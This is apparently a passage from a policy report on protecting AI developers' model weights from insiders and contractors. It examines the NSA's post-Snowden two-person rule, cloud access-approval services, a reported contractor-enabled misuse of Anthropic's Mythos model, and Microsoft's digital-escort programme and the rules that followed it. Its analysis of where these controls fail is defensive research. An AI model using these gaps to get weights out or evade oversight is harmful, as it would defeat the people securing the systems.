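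Two people can also conspire. If one contractor in 2,000 is hostile, as in the invented figures used earlier, two picked independently at random would both be hostile about once in four million pairs. But real pairs are not random, because a hostile engineer can choose a friend as the approver, or someone who never reads requests, in which case no conspiracy is needed. The Akhter twins, who worked for the same company, could have approved each other's requests. NIST suggests rotating approval duty to reduce collusion. For contractors, requiring one approver to work for the developer would also make sense, since two people from the same agency share a manager and perhaps an interest in hiding a mistake.

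### The NSA's two-person rule

Organisations often adopt two-person rules after an insider betrays them. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Schneier recalls that the US Navy put encryption keys under two-person control after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. The best record of what happens when a large computing organisation adopts such a rule comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence.

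Edward Snowden was a contractor and system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. The Department of Defense Inspector General counted about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents taken from the agency's systems in the breach, between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that about 1,000 system administrators had Snowden's level of authority in certain parts of the network. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors.

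Alexander announced that an administrator would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms and required people to enter in teams of two. It had some 15,000 sites to fix, which he said would take time. In August he announced a plan to use automation to cut the number of administrators from 1,000 to 100, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*. HuffPost quoted his reasoning that people had been transferring data and securing networks, work that machines would probably do better.

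Congress later asked the inspector general to check the results. The auditors chose seven of the agency's 40 new measures, the ones they thought mattered most for insider threats, and visited four sites in 2016. Their report, which the government released with heavy redactions, concluded that the NSA had fully implemented two of the seven, partly implemented two, and failed to implement three. Two-person access to data centres was one of the partly implemented measures. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising people to enter, but at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks inside, which weakened the safeguard because either person could open a rack while the other wasn't looking.

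According to the auditors, the NSA did not know before the breach how many privileged users it had, and it had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013 it took privileges away from a group of users and made them email a justification to get them back. Officials said they considered every email. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, and so did the number of people allowed to move data on removable drives. Each request may have had a good reason, but an approver who sees one request at a time does not see the total, so somebody else has to set a limit and check the total against it. The auditors recommended regular reviews of how many privileged users the agency's work required, along with consistent procedures for approvers.

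In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that it had counted some that were only partly in place. In its reply, the agency called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that no single tactic can remove the threat. It agreed with the auditors' recommendations, though FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) notes that all of them are blacked out in the public version.

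Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that in March 2018 the NSA's inspector general still listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms as not properly implemented. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) reports the same finding, more than eight years after Alexander's announcement.

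These audits tested whether the NSA had put the rule into practice, so they are evidence of how hard the rule is to introduce, not of whether it stops thieves. The agency did not finish introducing it, despite a recent disaster, a direct order from its director and a workforce used to secrecy. An AI developer has far fewer than 15,000 places to protect, which should make the job easier. But it also depends more on people who work remotely, and a rule about who may enter a server room does not restrict them. For remote administrators, the developer needs the other half of Alexander's plan, which requires a second person for the access itself.

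### When the customer approves the host's engineers

On rented machines, both the engineer and the approver may work for the hosting provider. Microsoft and Google sell services that let the customer approve or refuse access. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see a customer's data first gets approval inside Microsoft, and the request then goes to a person the customer has named. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the request lapses if the customer does not answer within four days. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for eight hours by default.

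Google's Access Approval works in a similar way. The customer sees which resource the Google employee wants to open, why, when the access would end, which country the employee's office is in, and which country the employee is in at the time. The customer does not see the employee's name, so it cannot compare the request with a staff list or notice that the same person keeps asking. The customer can have approvals signed with its own cryptographic key, which makes them hard to forge.

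Both companies publish exceptions. For Azure, Microsoft excludes emergencies outside normal procedures, such as major outages. It also excludes external legal demands and cases where an engineer accidentally comes across customer data while troubleshooting the platform, for example when capturing network traffic. Google excludes access required by law and access by its own automated systems.

For an AI developer, the most serious gap is probably platform work. A host's engineer who patches a hypervisor or updates firmware isn't asking to open the customer's files, so the customer may get no request, even though the same rights could expose model weights in memory. The emergency exception applies just when many engineers are working in a hurry with broad rights. When the customer does refuse a request, the host's own software enforces the refusal. These approval services defend well against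 a curious or careless engineer and against improper access through normal support channels, but less well against someone who controls the platform underneath. Little is public about whether AI developers use them on their largest training clusters.

### Two-party approval at AI developers

AI developers describe similar rules for their own staff. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person must approve access to the storage holding weights in its research environment, and that grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. Its access system also used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. This could help an approver who doesn't know which narrower role would be enough.

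Anthropic argued in 2023 that nobody should have permanent access to critical production systems, and that staff should instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. When it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it said its more than 100 security controls included two-party authorization for access to model weights.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and they omit how often the second person refuses a request, how many people can change the rules, and whether the rules cover a hosting provider's engineers. An administrator who can read a running server's memory does not need to request access through the developer's system.

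### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without taking its weights. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, also credits Bloomberg with the details about the contractor's access and the guessed address.

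Anthropic confirmed to CBS News that it was investigating reported access through a vendor, but did not confirm the contractor's part or the guessed address. In late April, according to VKTR, the company had not said whether it knew how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. No result of the investigation appears to have become public by early December 2026.

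Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends least privilege and just-in-time access for outside companies in response to the incident. If Bloomberg's account is right, least privilege is more relevant, because the contractor's access would have been legitimate for some other work but broader than that work required. An account limited to the models named in its task would not have given access to Mythos, even to a person who knew the address. An expiry time would not have helped during working hours. An approver could not have caught the group either, because it used existing access and had no reason to file a request.

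The number of authorised users makes individual approval even harder. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. No approver can review each of their sessions. A developer that shares a model this widely has to rely on each account's permissions, and it has to trust each partner to limit how many people it gives access.

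## Escorted sessions: Microsoft's digital escorts

An approver decides whether a contractor may start a task but usually sees none of the work that follows, whereas an escort stays while the work is done. With a *digital escort*, an engineer who lacks authorisation sends commands to an authorised escort, who enters them at a computer in a different place. Microsoft maintained cloud systems for the US Defense Department this way for nearly a decade, with some of the engineers in China. Most public knowledge of the programme comes from ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, which revealed it in July 2025.

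The analogy with AI developers is fairly close, because Microsoft also rents computers to them and its escorts, like the supervisor of the failing storage node, had to judge commands from someone who knew the system better than they did.

### A way around the citizenship rule

As federal agencies moved data from their own servers to commercial clouds, the cloud companies' employees took over maintenance that government staff had done. The Defense Department required anyone who handled its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. But Microsoft had engineers around the world, with large operations in India, China and the European Union.

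Microsoft sent Indy Crowley, a senior program manager, to reassure officials. Crowley told ProPublica that the Defense Department raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. He called this a nonstarter because the extra labour costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government. He described hiring escorts to supervise the existing engineers as "the path of least resistance".

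Crowley also argued that foreign engineers added little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on products from other suppliers, such as IBM, and the official could not say for certain. The comparison is partly fair, but a supplier can test a finished product for months before releasing the same version to many customers. A command in a repair session runs immediately on one customer's system, and its author may be the only person who has understood it.

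A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said that Tom Keane, then the vice president in charge of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, embraced the idea because it would let the company scale up. The former employee opposed it as too risky and said that Keane and Crowley dismissed the objection. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the concept, recalled that it allowed Microsoft to "go to market faster". In June 2016 Microsoft announced that it had FedRAMP authorisation to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and it began using the escort system at about the same time.

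Microsoft's engineers had also described several safer methods in a patent that the company applied for in November 2015, with Nair among the inventors (Palanivel, Ward and colleagues, 2018, *Maintaining control over restricted data during deployment to cloud computing environments*). In the safest, either software carries out repairs that authorised staff have approved beforehand, or an outside engineer picks an operation, and an authorised operator approves it and removes any restricted data from the results before the engineer sees them. Just-in-time access is the next safest. Palanivel and colleagues rank escort sessions as probably the least secure, because the engineer works with all of the escort's rights and may glimpse restricted data before the escort can end the session. They suggest that a company could try a safer method first and use a less safe one if it fails.

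The patent describes an escort session in which both people control the mouse and keyboard. It doesn't establish that Microsoft used this design, and ProPublica's sources described sessions in which the escort entered the commands.

Palanivel and colleagues wanted outside engineers to help because the authorised staff might be too few or lack the expertise. *Just-in-time access based on screening criteria to maintain control of restricted data* (Prasad, Nair and colleagues, 2020), a related patent that also lists Keane as an inventor, gives the same reason. Escorts belong to the authorised group, so people at Microsoft had described the skills gap years before it became a scandal.

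The patents treat frequent repairs as unavoidable. *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 3*, by a former Azure engineer who blogs as isolveproblems, blames them on haste. Azure's designers meant it to run without anyone touching individual machines, but according to the blogger, Microsoft launched it unfinished, and engineers have repaired machines by hand every day since, in both commercial and government clouds. The blogger had clashed with management over these problems, so this is one side of a dispute. If the account is right, more reliable software would have meant fewer sessions to supervise. Automating repairs on an AI cluster would likewise reduce the need to give outsiders access.

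### How a session worked

A session began when a Microsoft engineer, for instance one in China, filed a ticket to take on a repair. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on Teams, Microsoft's video-calling software. The engineer might briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to trace a fault. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's cloud with limited inspection. An escort who suspected something malicious would end the session and file an incident report, according to Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system.

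The engineer never needed a password, and the escort could stop the work at any moment. But the engineer supplied both the commands and the explanation of them. Suppose the engineer says that a script deletes old log files, and sends a one-line command to run it. The escort can check that the command names the right script, but has to read and understand the script to know what it will do. Erickson gave a similar example, a harmful script called "fix_servers.sh", and said that escorts "would have no idea".

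Microsoft had a further check called Lockbox. Microsoft told ProPublica that one of its employees in the United States reviewed requests for safety or other concerns, but declined to explain how. Its documentation for Microsoft 365, its online office software, describes Lockbox as the system that handles all staff access. An employee submits a request with a justification, and an authorised manager has to approve it. If Lockbox worked the same way for escorted sessions, the reviewer judged the reason for a session before it started, without seeing any commands the engineer wrote later.

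### Who the escorts were

Many escorts worked for staffing companies, not for Microsoft. Microsoft first hired them through contacts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and later through other companies, including Insight Global and ASM Research, a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture. A member of Insight Global's escort team told ProPublica anonymously that the team had roughly 50 people and handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. The total number of escorts is not public. ProPublica's reporters searched LinkedIn and found more than 100 people connected with the work, most of whom had recently left the military.

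Former soldiers were attractive hires because they already had security clearances. Insight Global advertised for an escort in January 2025 at $18 to $28 an hour. The main requirement was a valid "secret" clearance from the Defense Department, and specific technical skills were listed as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The anonymous escort said people got these jobs because they had clearances, not because they were software engineers.

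Insight Global replied that it checks candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trains those it hires. The escort said that the training fell far short of closing the gap and that the work varied too much to learn on the job. A rough estimate supports the second point. If "hundreds" means about 300 sessions a month with engineers in China, each member of the team handled about six of them. Even with additional sessions for engineers elsewhere, an escort whose sessions involve a firewall one day and a database the next gets little practice with either.

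### The case for escorting

Microsoft's main defence was that its foreign engineers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". This was a real protection, because an engineer without an account cannot log in later unsupervised, and a thief who steals that engineer's password cannot use it to enter the government's cloud. Erickson said that escorts were "somewhat technically proficient" but were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customers' data and personal information, whether by accident or on purpose. An attentive escort can notice an open folder of personnel files without being a programmer.

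An AI developer would get part of the same benefit, because nobody can extract terabytes of model weights over a video call. But a command pasted by the escort could still copy the weights to another machine, or install a program that copies them later, when no escort is watching.

Former staff defended the arrangement on other grounds. Erickson said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. He added that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the people who work on that service know how to fix it, so the Defense Department could not simply have used someone else. He accepted that an escort cannot prevent an engineer from doing harm, but said the arrangement provides "a recording and a witness", which might deter someone who expects to be identified. Nair said that escorts completed role-specific training before touching any live system, and that audit logs could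 alert Microsoft or the government to problems. He concluded that "residual risk is minimal".

Microsoft said it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and to use the specific commands they would need. It also cited automated code reviews, in which software searches code for vulnerabilities, and said it assumed that anyone with access to live systems could pose a risk. In its documentation for Azure Government, the version of Azure for US agencies, Microsoft also says that its staff get just-in-time access, confirm their identity with a smartcard, and connect from locked-down workstations on which they are not administrators.

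Several of these controls would have limited a hostile engineer, but how much is unclear. A locked-down workstation prevents an escort from installing unapproved software on it, but a harmful command can still damage the server. Automated review covers only code that passes through it, and Microsoft has not said whether that included commands and scripts that engineers sent during a session. There also seems to be no public information on how often escorts ended sessions or filed incident reports, or on whether Microsoft ever tested them with a fake malicious command. Without that information, nobody outside the company can check Nair's estimate.

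When the customer is commercial, no citizenship rule requires the host to provide an escort, so the host's engineer who repairs an AI developer's rented machines may work alone once a manager has approved the access. Even an escort with little expertise would add someone who can ask questions and end the session.

### Commands the escorts could not judge

The anonymous escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." For example, the escort said, an engineer could install an update that would let an outsider into the network. The escort was sure that somebody would eventually catch this, but didn't know whether that would happen before any damage was done.

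A project manager who helped hire the first escorts warned a counterpart at Microsoft that the low pay, which Microsoft set, would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Defense Department's IT agency, described a session as a meeting between a person "you really don't trust" and one who is "not really capable".

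Much of this evidence comes from a few people, some of them anonymous. But Erickson, who defends the programme, agrees with its critics that an escort could miss a malicious script, and the job advertisement shows that technical skill was optional. The two sides disagree about how likely an engineer was to be hostile and how much the other controls would have caught. Whether more expert reviewers would have done better is a separate question, and there is experimental research on it.

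Erickson said he had no reason to suspect someone more because of their country of origin. But Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security forces. The state could place an intelligence officer in one of these jobs or question the engineers already there, who might have to cooperate even if they meant no harm. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the NSA, said that he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that".

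Even perfect escorts would not have removed all of the risk. An engineer has to know how a system works to repair it, and ProPublica's sources said the foreign engineers learned detailed information about the federal cloud that hackers could exploit. An AI developer's contractors would similarly learn its network layout and machine names. Such details can help an intruder, as knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits reportedly did in the Mythos case.

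Better supervision might have cost less than Crowley's argument implies, because Microsoft had other options besides cheap escorts and an all-American workforce. If a qualified engineer had spent half an hour checking each of 300 sessions a month, the work would have taken 150 hours, about one full-time job. In practice it would have taken several engineers working part-time, because no single engineer knows every product, and checking commands before they ran would have delayed urgent repairs. The session count and the half hour are guesses, but they suggest that Microsoft could have afforded expert review of at least the riskiest sessions.

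### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about escorting and that the government had approved it. The company regularly submits a security plan to the Defense Department, and ProPublica obtained the one dated February 28, 2025. Microsoft wrote, two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan under the heading "Escorted Access", that a screened operator escorts any "non-screened personnel" who request access to Azure Government. The plan did not mention that these personnel included foreigners working abroad, that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company, or that Microsoft had operations in China.

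An official who read "non-screened personnel" could easily have pictured an American employee whose background check was still under way. Microsoft's public documentation gives a similar impression by stating that the company confirms the US citizenship of all support and operational staff before giving them access to Azure Government systems. This can be literally true of a system that engineers in China help maintain, if only the escort counts as having access.

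DISA reviewed the plan and accepted it. When ProPublica asked about digital escorts a few months later, an agency spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". Microsoft then told the reporter, Renee Dudley, which document to look in. She suggested that DISA search it for the word "escort", and a few days later the agency acknowledged that it used escorts in some unclassified systems. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known of the practice either. He called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, blamed Microsoft for a vague description and the department for accepting it.

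An outside firm, Kratos, also assessed Microsoft's security. It guided Microsoft through its first authorisations and then carried out the annual assessments. FedRAMP and the Defense Department rely on such assessors, but the cloud company hires and pays them. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

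A former Microsoft employee who worked with Kratos on several accreditations said, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently" denied this and pointed out that an independent non-profit body audits its impartiality and competence. No public evidence shows that Kratos shaped its findings to please Microsoft. Kratos described its job as determining whether a company has documented its security controls accurately, so it could have done that job honestly and still missed the problem. The sentence about escorted access was accurate but incomplete. An AI developer that relies on a host's audit reports should therefore ask the host directly who does the repairs, which countries they work from and who employs their escorts.

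The anonymous escort reported the knowledge gap to Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025, and said the company repeatedly thanked them. Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for Insight Global as a software developer, contacted a Defense Department hotline in 2024 and wrote to several members of Congress. The complaint reached DISA's inspector general by July. Schiller said the office interviewed him under oath and also interviewed three other people connected with Insight Global. In August the office closed the case as a matter for DISA's management and passed the information to them. What management did with it is not public. Schiller also believed that Microsoft was conspiring with the Chinese government, but ProPublica found no proof of this. His belief may have made a sound warning easier to dismiss, though there is no evidence that it influenced the inspector general.

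### The end of the China-based work

On July 18, 2025, days after the first article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems. According to ProPublica, Microsoft announced hours later that engineering teams in China no longer provided technical help for the department's clouds. The speed of the change suggests that these engineers were easier to replace than the argument from cost and expertise implied. But Microsoft declined to say who would replace them, and it may have used escorted foreign engineers in other countries.

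The following week ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for other departments too, again with digital escorts. These engineers worked on the Government Community Cloud, which holds less sensitive, unclassified data. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used this cloud, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division used it for criminal and civil investigations. Microsoft confirmed the practice and indicated that it would end China-based support there as well.

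When ProPublica asked the other large cloud providers what they did, Amazon and Oracle said they used no support staff in China for federal customers, which leaves open whether they used staff elsewhere. Google said it had no digital escort programme and supported its sensitive systems with trained people who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If so, a large cloud company can staff such systems without escorts, though Google did not say what this costs. These answers cover only government work, so an AI developer cannot assume they apply to the machines it rents from these companies.

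Escorting did not necessarily end. Despite Hegseth's statement about engineers from any country, the Pentagon told ProPublica in August that foreign engineers with escorts might still be "an acceptable risk" for some infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. They would be able to view systems but not operate them. This is closer to Microsoft's description of its own programme than Hegseth's statement suggests, because Microsoft had also said that its foreign engineers had no direct access. An engineer who can only view a system can still dictate a harmful command to an escort who does not understand it.

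### Investigations without published results

The Pentagon started with a two-week review. In August Hegseth's office called the department's investigation of foreign personnel "complete" and said it had identified possible actions, but would not describe them. Later that month Hegseth presented "initial findings" in a video, according to MeriTalk. These were mainly decisions: the department was ending the use of Chinese nationals to service its clouds and had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. The department did not publish the letter.

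Hegseth announced two further inquiries. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* reports that an outside auditor would examine the escort programme, including code that Chinese nationals had submitted. The department did not name the auditor. Separately, the department would investigate whether the engineers had put anything into the code without its knowledge.

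Neither inquiry appears to have published any conclusions by early December 2026. The Pentagon had not answered a question about their status when ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* appeared in December 2025. In July 2026 it told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced a newer audit in March, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments*, to examine access by contractors in "countries of concern". Congress had required this in the defence law that bars engineers in China from the department's clouds.

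Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the escort programme for spying or sabotage. Coker wondered whether the programme might explain some past attacks on the United States, but offered no evidence. The best-known candidate would be the 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud. A federal review board blamed that breach on security failures at Microsoft and did not mention escorts in its report. Coker and Sherman both sat on the board, and neither recalled it discussing escorts.

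Years without a known attack are some evidence that most of the engineers were honest, but weaker evidence that all of them were, because the escorts could not recognise a harmful command and would have had little to report. Finding a harmful command afterwards would take a lot of work. At 300 sessions a month, Insight Global's team alone would have handled 3,600 a year with engineers in China. An auditor would need the recordings, the scripts as they were on the day, and people who understand each product. Microsoft has not said how long it kept the recordings or scripts.

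## US government rules on who may escort whom

Years before Microsoft hired any escorts, federal rules already required escorts to understand the work they supervised. The requirement is in control MA-5 of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel* reproduces the current text. An organisation must keep a list of authorised maintenance workers and check that anyone who works without an escort has the right authorisations. For everyone else, it must designate a supervisor with the "required access authorizations and technical competence".

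An older version of the control, which appears in Open Security Architecture's *MA-05 Maintenance Personnel*, required only that the supervisor be authorised. NIST had added a requirement for technical competence by its 2013 edition, about three years before Microsoft began using digital escorts.

MA-5(1), an addition to the control, covers maintenance workers who lack clearances or are not US citizens. Escorts who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified" must supervise them. Before the work starts, the organisation must also wipe the system's memory and remove or disconnect its disks. If it cannot do this for some component, it must devise other controls.

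MA-5(1) therefore provides for cases in which foreigners maintain government systems, and it does not exclude any country. Microsoft's arrangement had some basis in the catalogue, but the escorts' qualifications were its weak point. No one has published a finding that the company broke the rule, and "technically qualified" is vague enough that Microsoft could argue it had complied.

NIST is stricter about classified systems, where maintenance workers need clearances and, except on some systems shared with allies, US citizenship. Another addition requires authorisation for people who work near a system without maintaining it, such as cleaners, unless someone escorts them.

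### From the server room to the video call

MA-5(1) makes the most sense for an in-person visit, such as when a technician comes to replace a power supply. The staff have already removed the disks and cleared the memory, so the machine contains nothing worth stealing. The escort can see the technician's hands and would probably notice an unexpected device being plugged into a port, even without knowing much about power supplies.

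The older version of MA-5 already applied to both local and remote maintenance, so it didn't have to be rewritten for the cloud, but it offers much less protection there. The fault is often in software that has to keep running during the repair, with customers' data in memory and on the disks, and the escort sees typed commands rather than physical work. FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its sets of controls for cloud providers, requires the escort but not the removal of data. Much more then depends on the escort's skill, because removing the data protects the customer even when the escort doesn't understand the work.

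For some jobs, an AI developer could remove the data before the engineer starts, by moving the checkpoints off a failing storage node and erasing the copies left behind. This doesn't help with a fault that appears only during a live training run. It also doesn't stop the engineer from installing bad firmware, which would handle the checkpoints once they were moved back.

NIST's explanation of the control, which Open Security Architecture reprints, ties competence to the particular maintenance job, so an escort who knows firewalls is not necessarily competent to supervise a database repair. NIST also allows an organisation that needs vendors or consultants at short notice to give them temporary credentials, for one use or a very short time, after assessing the risk. An organisation that cannot find a qualified escort at night might choose this option, and the outsider could then work alone.

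### The changes of September 2025

Two months after the first article about digital escorts, the Defense Department tightened its Security Requirements Guide for cloud providers. According to ProPublica, only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems. Their escorts must be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology they are providing access to". Providers must also log the identities of the escort and the escorted engineer, including country of origin, as well as the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

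The guide is less strict than Hegseth's call in July to exclude all foreign engineers. An engineer in India, for example, can apparently still direct a repair through an authorised escort.

The phrase "technically qualified" was not new either, since MA-5(1) contains it. The new wording is more specific because it ties the qualification to the product under repair. But the published wording doesn't mention an exam, a certificate or a minimum amount of experience, and the department does not seem to have explained publicly how it will check qualifications. The provider probably decides who is qualified, and an outside assessor then checks the paperwork. Microsoft might have passed such a check before 2025, since it and Insight Global both said they trained their escorts. A more convincing test would slip harmful commands into practice sessions and count how many the escorts stop.

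The logging rule may do more to improve escorts' skills than the requirement that they be "qualified". Once a log links each command to a named escort, an auditor can pick a database repair and ask what the escort knows about databases. Providers that expect this question have a reason to assign escorts more carefully.

### Section 1692

Congress put the country restriction into law because a department can rewrite its own guide at any time. President Trump signed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025. As ProPublica describes it, section 1692 requires the defence secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems.

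Published summaries disagree about whom the ban covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, written about the final bill, describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations". ProPublica likewise says it covers anyone "based in" those countries. But GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even if an American supervises them.

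The disagreement probably comes from an earlier draft. Stefanik (2025), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, proposed to bar any "citizen of a foreign country of concern", whether or not a US citizen supervised the work. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* summarises a section of the House bill in nearly the same words, and the firm's later article seems to have reused them. The final law therefore more likely sets a ban by location. However, the evidence for this reading is two news reports, and GovWin IQ's later article also appeared after the final text.

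The citizenship and location versions of the ban treat some people in opposite ways. A Chinese citizen who lives in Seattle could not work on the department's clouds under a citizenship ban but could under a location ban, if they met the other rules. An American who lives in Shanghai would be barred only under the location ban. A company could comply with a location ban by moving its Chinese engineers to Canada.

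Supervision by an American probably makes no difference under either version, because Congress was reacting to a programme in which every session had an escort. Stefanik's draft makes this almost certain. It defines direct access as the ability to change a system through "proxy, virtual, administrative, or programmatic means", which seems to include dictating commands to an escort. Indirect access covers obtaining technical information about the system, such as its configuration, network layout, security controls or access logs. Microsoft's defence that its engineers in China had no direct access would probably have failed under these definitions. In August 2025 the Pentagon considered letting some escorted foreigners view systems without operating them, which the draft would also have made illegal for citizens of the listed countries. If the final law defines indirect access more narrowly,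 engineers in China might still be able to read logs and advise colleagues elsewhere.

Section 1692 does not cover clouds that serve only civilian agencies. FedRAMP's only guidance to those providers on the nationality of maintenance staff is that they should document any requirements, or the lack of them. Even that would have improved on Microsoft's security plan, which did not mention foreign engineers. Section 1692 also doesn't cover the cluster on which an AI developer trains a commercial model, unless the cluster is part of a Defense Department cloud.

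The defence secretary had to brief the congressional defence committees on the changes by June 1, 2026, and must do so every year for the next three years. According to ProPublica, the annual briefings must cover how well the controls work, any security incidents and recommendations for further action. No public account of the first briefing seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even a short public version would help, because there is little other evidence on whether the new escorts are any better.

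### Later rules and bills

The US government has continued to write rules about foreign suppliers, but few deal with escorts. The cyber subcommittee's draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists no new section on escorts or on foreign access to defence clouds. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to the same bill that would require companies that handle personnel data to state that they do not rely on software, networks or storage located in certain foreign countries or run by companies from those countries. It is unclear what became of the amendment.

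In May 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule on disclosing who owns and controls its contractors. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), companies with defence contracts or subcontracts above $5 million would have to disclose foreign ownership, control and influence, even if they handle nothing classified. The rule would apply to subcontractors at every level, so it could cover an agency hired by a host's facilities firm. It would generally exempt commercial products and services, though a senior official could demand disclosure for some contracts that involve sensitive data or systems. Because the rule concerns a company's owners and not the people it sends, an American staffing company could satisfy it and still send foreign engineers.

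The department still regards escorting as useful in other settings. *DOW Issues Guidance to Mitigate Vendor Threats in Overseas Operations* (Smith, 2026) describes a June instruction on risky vendors outside the United States. A commander can have a vendor removed from contracts if the threat rating is "high" or "critical" and the assessment behind it is sound enough. Below that threshold, the commander should first try milder steps, such as barring someone from a base, changing the contract or requiring an escort.

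### Better escorts or excluded countries

Nobody has shown that an engineer abused Microsoft's programme, so the table compares the two remedies against possible attacks and mistakes. It assumes that the escort is qualified in the product and that the bans cover indirect access.

| What could happen | Qualified escort | Ban by location | Ban by citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese engineer in Shanghai sends a harmful script | May stop it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
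| The same engineer moves to Canada and sends it from there | May stop it | No effect | Prevents it |
| A Chinese engineer in Shanghai learns the network's layout during repairs | Little effect | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| An honest engineer in India sends a faulty command | May stop it | No effect | No effect |
| A North Korean works as an escorted engineer under an American's name | May stop harmful commands | No effect until someone discovers the fraud | No effect until someone discovers the fraud |
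| An American with full access turns hostile | No effect, because nobody escorts them | No effect | No effect |

Escorts can catch both mistakes and attacks by engineers from any country, but only if they recognise the problem. A ban stops fewer kinds of harm, but it does not depend on anyone's judgement during a session and is easier to audit. An inspector can check where a company's support teams work, but would have to test hundreds of escorts to find out whether they understand what they watch. MA-5 had required competence for years while Microsoft's escorts said they could not judge the commands, which is a good reason to doubt that repeating the word in a new guide will be enough.

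Clear bans can fail too. The department already had a citizenship rule for people who handled its sensitive cloud data, but Microsoft got around it by counting only the escort as having access. The definition of indirect access therefore matters as much as the list of countries.

Neither remedy would have stopped the Akhter twins, who were Americans with their own access. Section 1623 of the same defence act comes closer to addressing that problem. It gives the Defense Department's insider-threat programme a permanent basis in law, according to *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The programme must detect users of any nationality who access, use or transmit classified or other controlled information on the department's systems without authorisation. It must begin operating by October 2027 and reach full capability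 a year later. Congress also wanted a plan for more monitoring of users on unclassified networks.

### What the remedies cost

Crowley argued that replacing all of Microsoft's foreign maintenance engineers with Americans would make the cloud too expensive. That argument is much weaker against a ban on four countries, because a global company can give the work to its engineers in India or Europe. If Microsoft's teams in China knew certain products best, their replacements may still be slower and make more mistakes at first. Microsoft does not seem to have published repair times or error rates that would show this.

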